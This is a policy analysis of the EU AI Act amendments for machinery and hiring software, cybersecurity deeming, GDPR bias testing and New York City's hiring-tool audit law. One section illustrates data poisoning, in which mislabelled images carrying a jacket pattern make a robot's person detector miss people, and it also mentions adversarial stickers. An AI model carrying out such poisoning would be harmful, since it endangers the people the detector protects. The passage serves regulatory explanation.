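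EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, confirms that ordinary machinery safety requirements also continue to apply. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and contains some AI rules. A manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways, and control systems that evolve must meet specific requirements. The ETUC representatives write that the Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. That is fair for matters such as training data, but AI in machinery is still subject to regulation before 2028.

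The more serious risk begins on 2 August 2028. If machinery had remained in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically on that day. Now they will apply only if the Commission has completed its delegated acts, and the amendment contains no fallback. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to an act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt and notify the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers need the text much earlier to design products around it. The ETUC representatives reasonably ask for a timetable with milestones well before the deadline.

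In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Under new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI that complies with the relevant standards is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI. But Annex III will not contain those requirements until the delegated acts add them. Until then, the standards can guide manufacturers but do not oblige them to do anything. As the ETUC representatives argue, standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

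Article 20(10) could also lead to false assurance once the requirements are in place. It does not expressly limit the presumption to the requirements that a standard covers, though the amendment's preamble does. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard cited so far, covers only quality management, so a court should not presume from compliance with it that a robot's person detector works.

Existing machinery standards have a similar limit. Reviewers have been checking about 670 of them against the new Regulation, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission plans to restrict the legal effect of standards that do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A manufacturer of Part B machinery that has fully followed such a standard may still need a notified body for the AI.

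Certificates issued under the Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements, so the manufacturer may need a supplementary certificate for AI, cybersecurity or both. A factory that buys a robot with a valid certificate from 2025 should ask whether anyone has assessed its AI since then.

The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the transfer spares a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to 600,000 euros in the first year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the British view that few machines would qualify as high-risk, unless "typical" means typical of the firms affected. As with medical devices, a single assessment procedure was already available in Section A, so most of any saving would have to come from lighter requirements or less paperwork.

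There is no official estimate to compare with the industry's. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, says that the Commission's original proposal did not include the machinery transfer and that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal.

### The conditions for deemed cybersecurity

The deeming rule was already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, when legislators used the 2026 amendment to repeat it in new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, where it would be easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

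The text of Article 12, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), sets three conditions for a high-risk AI system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act:

1. The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of that Act's Annex I, which concern the product itself.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II, which concern the handling of vulnerabilities after they come to light.
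3. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

If all three conditions are met, the system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The third condition makes the rule almost circular, because the manufacturer must first demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. A declaration that covers only ordinary cybersecurity is therefore not enough. The rule spares the manufacturer from proving cybersecurity twice but does not lower the standard. The manufacturer must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

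A provider can meet the conditions without an outside check. As a rule, the AI Act's conformity procedure also covers the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. For hiring software, that procedure is internal control, so the provider's own declaration on cybersecurity also counts as proof under the AI Act. Certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical" are an exception. If the AI Act would allow internal control for them, their cybersecurity must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedures, which can involve a notified body or a European cybersecurity certificate.

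### Poisoned data and manipulated inputs

Ordinary security measures such as passwords, encryption and software updates mainly stop intruders from entering a system or exploiting a fault in its code. Some attacks on AI require neither, because an attacker can poison the training data so that the model learns something false, or manipulate the inputs to a sound model.

Suppose the robot's person detector is trained on 100,000 images. An attacker at a data supplier adds 200 images of people in jackets with a particular pattern and labels them as empty floor. The manufacturer tests the detector on 5,000 other images, none showing the pattern, and it detects 99 per cent of the people. In the factory, it may miss anyone who wears such a jacket. Nobody has broken into the robot, and the test result is accurate for the images used. In a manipulated-input attack, by contrast, the training data is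 clean, but someone puts a specially designed sticker on a jacket to confuse the detector.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against both kinds of attack where appropriate. Because the third condition refers to the protection required by Article 15, a manufacturer cannot properly use the deeming rule while ignoring these attacks. Recital 51 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act supports this reading, since it states that the manufacturer's risk assessment should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks (manipulated inputs). The recital also limits deemed compliance to the requirements that the declaration covers.

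As written, the rule covers attacks specific to AI, but the manufacturer's declaration looks the same whether engineers spent months attacking the model or only checked its passwords. To tell the difference, a buyer or authority has to examine the risk assessment and tests behind the declaration, including where the training data came from. If the provider assessed itself, the product may go on sale before anyone outside the company has examined this evidence.

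Attacks also overlap with ordinary errors. If a worker happens to wear a jacket whose pattern confuses the detector, the failure concerns robustness, which the deeming rule does not cover, but if a saboteur supplied the jacket, it concerns cybersecurity. Much of the same testing would prevent the injury in both cases, so a manufacturer that tests robustness thoroughly will find some of the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It is unlikely, however, to find a pattern that someone has hidden in the training data.

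### Why machinery makers gain little from the deeming rule

Machinery makers largely lose the benefit of the deeming rule when machinery moves to Section B. Article 42(3) of the AI Act does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act still refers to every high-risk AI system, but it deems a product to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, which no longer binds machinery directly. When the Commission writes similar requirements into the Machinery Regulation, neither provision will expressly cover them.

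Machinery law also has its own cybersecurity requirements, under which connecting a machine to another device must not make the machine dangerous. According to recital 53 of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of connected machines must comply with both laws. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can help them comply with the Machinery Regulation, but they must demonstrate the overlap themselves. A maker of connected robots faces machinery cybersecurity rules from January 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 and new AI requirements by August 2028.

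The manufacturers' associations estimated the cost of the overlapping cybersecurity rules at more than one million euros for each platform architecture, the technical design shared by a range of machines. They asked the Commission to postpone the machinery requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act applies. ETUC objected that the dangers of remote access to machines were already well known and that companies that had not prepared would not use the extra time. At the April 2026 meeting, the Commission said it did not foresee a delay. It was relying on EN 50742, a new standard that the standards bodies aimed to publish in October 2026, three months before the requirements take effect.

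## Hiring software in the European Union: bias testing and data protection law

The AI Act's exception for bias testing with sensitive data covers providers of hiring software but apparently not machinery makers. Hiring software providers probably need it more. The main danger of a program that ranks job applicants is that it ranks some of them lower because of ethnic origin or disability. To check for this, the provider may have to know which applicants belong to which group.

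A program that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a vacancy is high-risk under Annex III. The provider cannot avoid the full requirements by concluding that the program poses no significant risk, because that exemption excludes systems that profile people. From 2 December 2027, a new program of this kind must go through internal control, a procedure in which only the provider checks it before sale.

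### Why a bias test can need sensitive data

Article 10(2)(f) and (g) of the AI Act require the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so a provider can test for bias against women or older applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

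In a hypothetical test, the program scores 2,000 past applicants, 1,600 from an ethnic majority and 400 from a minority. It shortlists 480 of the majority (30 per cent) and 72 of the minority (18 per cent). A provider without data on ethnic origin would see only that the program had shortlisted 552 of the 2,000 applicants. Removing ethnic origin from the program's inputs would do little to close the gap, because postcodes, schools and languages carry some of the same information. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications, but the provider needs data on ethnic origin to detect and investigate it.

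Some tests avoid the problem. The provider could write 500 fictitious CVs, copy each one and change only the name, so that one version suggests a majority applicant and the other a minority applicant. If the scores differ, the program is reacting to names. But this test would not reveal whether the program marks down foreign degrees, which may be more common in the minority. The provider could also recruit volunteers who give explicit consent, though their CVs may not resemble those of real applicants. It is doubtful whether consent from real applicants would be valid, because they may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

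Where such substitutes fail, the two laws contradict each other, and the provider needs a special exception.

### The exception and its six conditions

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Its conditions applied in addition to those of Article 9 of the GDPR, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. The 2026 amendment replaced this exception with a new Article 4a. The GDPR allows EU law to permit the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, and recital 9 of the amendment classes detecting and correcting bias as such an interest. Legislators also wanted providers to be able to prepare early, so they tied the exception to the AI Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. Providers could therefore use the data 16 months before the duty to test for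 bias applied.

The provider may process sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The provider in the example would have to explain why paired CVs are not enough.
- Technical measures restrict re-use of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
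- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's GDPR records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The first condition depends partly on what counts as anonymised. A list of applicants without names may still identify people through their job histories. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, opened new guidance on this, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), for public comment.

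A pending reform may cause confusion about the last condition. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that Parliament voted on 24 November 2026 to exempt more mid-sized companies from keeping GDPR records, and that the Council has yet to approve the change. The exemption would not cover processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, so a provider that tests for bias using data on applicants' ethnic origin or health should not assume it will be exempt.

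A bias test needs enough sensitive data to distinguish a real gap from chance, but strict necessity is easy to misread as a rule to use as little data as possible. In the test on 2,000 applicants, the 12-point gap has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 80 majority and 20 minority applicants, the margin would be about 20 points. The same gap could then easily be due to chance, and the provider would have intruded on people's privacy while learning almost nothing.

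The ban on sharing and the duty to delete protect applicants, who could suffer lasting harm if a list of their ethnic origins or illnesses leaked. But these rules also make the provider's test hard to verify. On a literal reading, they bar the provider from giving an independent auditor access to the sensitive data, whereas New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring tools. An authority that investigates in 2029 may find a report of a good result but no data to repeat the test. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping the test code, the method and the totals for each group, but auditors and authorities would still have to trust that the totals are right.

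### What the data protection bodies asked for

The Commission's original proposal for Article 4a, from November 2025, was looser. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, responded on 20 January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported extending the exception in principle, because failed bias correction can harm more people than the test itself and no list of high-risk systems can include every system that puts people at risk. Most of their objections concerned the exception's limits.

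| Request | Final text | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary" in place of "necessary" | "Strictly necessary" for all providers and deployers | Yes |
| Limit the extension to the kinds of bias in Article 10(2) | The same kinds of bias, listed in Article 4a(2) | Yes |
| Require a "sufficiently serious" risk for systems that are not high-risk | No separate threshold of seriousness | Partly |
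| Give specific examples in a recital | One kind of example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences | Partly |
| Clarify whether "may" implies a duty to test | "May" remains, with a sentence ruling out any duty under the extension | Yes |
| Recognise data protection authorities as the first to supervise such processing | Not stated in Article 4a, but consistent with Article 2(7) | Partly |

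Legislators therefore adopted most of the advice. The missing threshold matters little for hiring, where a bias that costs people jobs is clearly serious, but it matters more for the many ordinary systems the exception now covers. The developer of an app that recommends evening classes could argue that a slight bias affects equal treatment and that it therefore needs data on its users' ethnic origin. The strict necessity requirement should block such weak arguments, but the developer is the first to judge whether the requirement is met.

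The EDPB and EDPS had mixed success elsewhere in the amendment. Legislators dropped the plan to abolish registration for Annex III systems whose providers consider them not high-risk, and shortened the required entry instead. The two bodies also wanted providers and deployers to remain responsible for ensuring that their staff know enough about AI, but the final Article 4 requires them only to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level. A recruiter may therefore know little about the scores they rely on, although the separate duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems should limit this.

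### Whether anyone tests the employer's own applicants

Article 4a(2) extends the exception, under the same six conditions, to employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to recital 9, this is because deployers can cause bias too. For example, an employer might set the cut-off at 70 points when the provider tested the program at 50. If the minority's scores cluster between 50 and 70, the higher cut-off excludes far more of them, even though the software has not changed.

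The employer may look for ethnic bias, but Article 4a does not require it to. The provider's duty is to examine its own data before the sale. If the employer does nothing, perhaps nobody will ever test for ethnic bias among the applicants the program ranks. The employer must still monitor the system under Article 26 of the AI Act, but it can do so without asking about ethnic origin. It must also obey discrimination law, and may discover a breach only when an applicant sues.

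Requiring every employer to test would be a poor remedy. A firm with 100 applicants would have to ask all of them for sensitive data and, given the margin of 20 points, usually could not tell bias from chance. Some applicants would decline to answer, and they might differ from those who answered.

Twenty such firms together have enough applicants for a useful test. The fourth condition prevents them from sending individual records to the provider, but each firm could count how many people from each group applied and how many the program shortlisted, and send only the totals. These totals are probably no longer personal data unless a group is so small that its totals identify someone. The provider should compare the groups within each firm before combining the results, because firms that attract more minority applicants may have jobs that are harder to get. The AI Act does not require anyone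 to organise this test, so it will happen only if the provider wants the results and its customers are willing to help.

### Keeping logs and deleting data

Providers and deployers must keep the logs that the AI Act requires and that are under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, an employer may keep personal data only as long as necessary, and applicants can ask for erasure.

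The duty to keep logs and the right to erasure mostly do not contradict each other. The GDPR permits an employer to refuse erasure if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The log also does not have to contain the whole application. If an applicant whom the program scored on 1 March asks for erasure in April, the employer can delete the CV once it no longer has a reason to keep it, and keep the application number, software version, score and time until at least 1 September.

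Deletion can also disadvantage the applicant. If the applicant alleges discrimination in August, the log may show a score of 43, but without the CV nobody can run the program again to find out why. Keeping CVs longer would preserve the evidence but also keep the details of every other rejected applicant on file. The sensible retention period depends largely on how long national law gives applicants to bring a claim, so neither the provider nor its declaration can set one period for every country where the provider sells the software.

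### Two impact assessments

An employer that uses the program will usually need a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. National authorities may add their own categories of processing that require an assessment, which has led to differences between countries, according to the research paper *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*. A company that recruits in several member states has to check each country's list.

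Article 27 of the AI Act also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Osborne Clarke gives public bodies and private providers of public services as examples. A city council that ranks applicants with the program must assess whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what the council will do if something goes wrong, while a supermarket chain that uses the same program on far more applicants does not have to. The applicants face much the same risk in both places, though the distinction makes some sense because the state has special duties towards citizens.

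Where the two assessments overlap, they mostly duplicate each other, and the AI Act partly remedies this. If the council's data protection impact assessment already meets some of the Article 27 requirements, the fundamental rights assessment complements it, so the council need not start again. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, expects that most organisations that need a fundamental rights assessment will also need a data protection assessment, but that those that need the latter often won't need the former. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that planned EU guidelines could let an organisation cover both in one document.

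Using one document would save work, provided the employer still answers both sets of questions. Data protection specialists may concentrate on access, security and deletion, and pay less attention to whether the cut-off score excludes disabled applicants. An employer could also copy the risk section from the provider's instructions. Its assessment would then repeat whatever the provider overlooked, even though it is supposed to consider the employer's own applicants.

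### Separate authorities and late guidance

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. Unless a member state gives both jobs to one authority, a provider could receive conflicting instructions. A market surveillance authority might consider the test on 2,000 applicants too small to find bias against people with a particular disability, while a data protection authority might object that the provider had already collected too much health data. The AI Act contains no simple rule for resolving such a dispute. The data protection authority has the stronger claim to decide whether the processing was lawful, because Article 4a is an exception to a GDPR prohibition and its conditions apply on top of the GDPR's own.

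The 2026 amendment obliges market surveillance authorities and the authorities that protect fundamental rights to cooperate. It also leaves data protection authorities free to demand information directly from companies, which matters because the EDPB and EDPS had warned against weakening their independence. The Commission's AI Office may also be involved. It supervises the provider, with some exceptions, if the provider or another company in its group also developed the general-purpose AI model the hiring software is built on. An employer outside that group remains under national supervision.

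Official guidance could settle many of these questions, but the EDPB and the Commission have been slow to produce it. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026 the forecast was a draft for consultation "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published draft.

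In September the EDPB adopted final guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its staff have promised that similar guidelines for the AI Act will include concrete examples and cover bias detection, risk assessment, transparency and accountability. Providers that began testing under Article 4a this year have had to interpret the six conditions without that help. Even once final, the AI Act guidelines will not bind the courts, and legislators are still negotiating a wider Digital Omnibus that could again change how the AI Act and the GDPR overlap.

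### What the GDPR statement in the declaration can prove

If a system processes personal data, Annex V of the AI Act requires the provider's declaration of conformity to include a statement that the system complies with the GDPR and the EU's related data protection laws.

That statement is broader than the check behind it, because conformity assessment covers only the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An employer who reads the declaration could reasonably assume that someone had checked the program against the entire GDPR.

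The statement also fits awkwardly with the GDPR. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product-safety law with some concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly protects a fundamental right. The GDPR places its duties on the organisations that process personal data, and they must do much of what it requires after the sale.

Two employers might buy the same CV program. The first tells applicants about the software, uses only the CVs they submit for the vacancy, has a recruiter read every application and deletes the files on schedule. The second runs the program on an old database of applicants for other jobs, tells none of them, rejects everyone who scores below 60 without human review, and keeps the results for ten years. The second employer very probably breaches several GDPR rules, including those on solely automated decisions. Both employers hold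 the same declaration, which the provider signed before either had processed any applications.

The declaration can still be useful if the provider did the work behind it. The provider knows whether it obtained its training CVs lawfully and whether it met the conditions of Article 4a. It can design the software so that an employer can delete records, retrieve one applicant's data and limit who sees the scores. A careful reader would take the declaration to cover these matters and to mean that the program can be used lawfully. An employer that wants more should ask for the evidence, including where the training CVs came from and the test results for each group. If the declaration is false even within those limits, the provider has signed a false statement, which an authority can hold against it.

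In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that data protection authorities may take such a self-declaration into account, but that it is not conclusive. Even a certificate under the GDPR's own voluntary scheme does not reduce an organisation's responsibility, so a provider's self-declaration under a different law seems unlikely to do so.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point to Article 2(7), which the 2026 amendment reworded. Under that article, EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR except through Article 4a and Article 59, which concerns the re-use of personal data in supervised test environments. The provider's declaration therefore gives the second employer no defence against a data protection authority, which can investigate it, fine it and order it to stop.

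This fully answers the claim that the declaration makes unlawful processing lawful. It does less to prevent false assurance, because an employer that believes the GDPR question is settled may skip its own impact assessment or never ask how long the software keeps scores. The data protection authority usually learns of such omissions from a complaint, and applicants who weren't told about the software have little reason to complain.

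## New York City's bias audits and the discrimination law they do not cover

New York City requires an outside auditor to test hiring software for bias and the employer to publish the results, whereas EU law leaves the testing to the software's provider. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

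### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. It applies to jobs at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

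However, the audit law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, it does so when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight, and experience and a written test 30 per cent each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit.

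The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a job with the employer or vendor or a financial stake in either. The city does not approve auditors, so they go through no process like the designation of notified bodies. A vendor may commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

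### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 45 of 150 women (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. That is below the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination practice that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. If the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

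The guideline is crude. In this example, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 10 points, so the gap could just about be due to chance. If the tool selected 40 per cent of 10,000 men and 34 per cent of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, which is above the guideline, but the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP's guidance confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75 per cent of Hispanic men and 25 per cent of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The guidance adds that discrimination law still applies.

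The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In another of DCWP's examples, an auditor could omit the 41 Native American applicants out of 2,584. The exception is justified statistically because two or three people can change a tiny group's ratio considerably, but it also means that audits may never report a result for the smallest minorities. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

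### What a good ratio can hide

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the selection rates for interviews are 9 per cent and 1 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.11.

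Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data for one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. The invented figures below show how pooling can hide a problem.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Office administration | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
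| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 300 (43%) | 130 of 300 (43%) | 1.00 |

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). Separate results for each kind of job would show the pattern in the table, but New York City's law does not require them.

The data also have gaps, because auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's sex or race from a name or photograph, and people who decline to state them drop out of the calculation. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) discuss challenges they met with data reliability and the range of groups covered. They work for a company that has built software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the audits but also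 know the practice well.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool does not "substantially" assist its decisions. It might also be looking for an auditor, have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website, or be withholding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.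 One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

Only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit. Fines for a year of daily violations would total at most about $547,500, while a discrimination suit can cost much more, and a low published ratio, such as 0.6, gives the claimant evidence.

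Selective publication can mislead even if every published audit is accurate. If 60 of 100 audited tools have good ratios, and employers publish 20 of those audits and one of the other 40, then 95 per cent of the published audits will show good ratios. A reader might conclude that almost all hiring tools treat groups alike, when 40 per cent of the audited tools have a ratio that deserves investigation.

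### The Comptroller's audit and what has changed since

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

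RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. The 17 may include several at one company, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies were at fault. The law's vagueness cannot explain the whole difference, because the auditors were applying the same law as the agency.

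In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said it had received few complaints. It received two in two years, according to the vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. But applicants may not know that software scored them, so the low number is weak evidence that employers were complying.

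DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more resources to do so. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November 2026 *Don't Try This in New York City*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and expect tougher enforcement.

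The agency divides its attention among hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still discussed Local Law 144 under the heading "Enforcement Gaps". More staff make penalties more likely, but do not show that employers are now publishing their audits.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its hiring algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age or disability, because it takes its categories from a federal reporting form that covers sex, race and ethnicity.

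If a tool selects 240 of 600 applicants under 40 and 80 of 400 aged 40 or over, the rates are 40 and 20 per cent, and the ratio for the older group is 0.5. The published summary could still show ratios near 1.00 throughout, because the audit does not cover age. Wright and colleagues point out that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

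In May 2025 the federal court in Northern California preliminarily certified an age discrimination collective against Workday, a group that applicants must opt into. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). If the court breaks up the collective, the age claims would have to continue as individual suits. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

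Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the features in dispute. That may be a good reason to treat the applicants' claims separately. But it would also weaken any attempt to defend the software with a pooled audit, because an average across many configurations is weak evidence of how one employer used it. One disputed feature, Fetch, shows recruiters people who applied for earlier jobs. New York City would apparently not require an audit of Fetch, because its law does not cover searches for people who have not applied for the job being filled.

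For an employer or vendor facing a race or sex claim, a published audit with high ratios is useful evidence if it covers the same tool, period and kind of job. It can also show that the defendant looked for bias. It would not defeat the claim by itself. Local Law 144 expressly preserves applicants' right to sue, and Wright and colleagues found no federal safe harbour for employers that publish audits. Against an age claim like the one in *Mobley*, the audit offers almost nothing. (Compliance as a defence to product liability claims raises different questions.)

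A low impact ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law either. US law can prohibit a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. This is called disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it measures what the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) puts that question at the centre of the law, and an impact ratio does not measure it. A test with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if it measures a skill the job needs, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may still exclude good applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

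Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection. A June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing that protection contradicts the federal ban on employment discrimination (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026). Federal officials may therefore be less likely to act on a bad audit, but private claimants can still use it.

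### Whether weak disclosure is better than none

Defenders of Local Law 144 can fairly say that before July 2023 the public had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 116 public audits. Two months earlier, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) had reported that about 25 companies had audits. A company or vendor can publish several audits, which may explain much of the difference, but Gerchick and colleagues also describe extensive difficulties in finding the audits and extracting their data.

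The law may also influence companies' internal decisions about hiring software. An employer that has to commission an audit must find out what its software does and decide whether it needs the software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces bias from algorithms, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

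The defence is convincing for individual tools. A rejected applicant's lawyer, a researcher or a company choosing between vendors can learn something from a published ratio of 0.7, even if it is incomplete. The defence is much weaker for the market as a whole, because without knowing how many employers withheld bad results, nobody can tell from the published audits whether hiring software is generally fair or becoming fairer.

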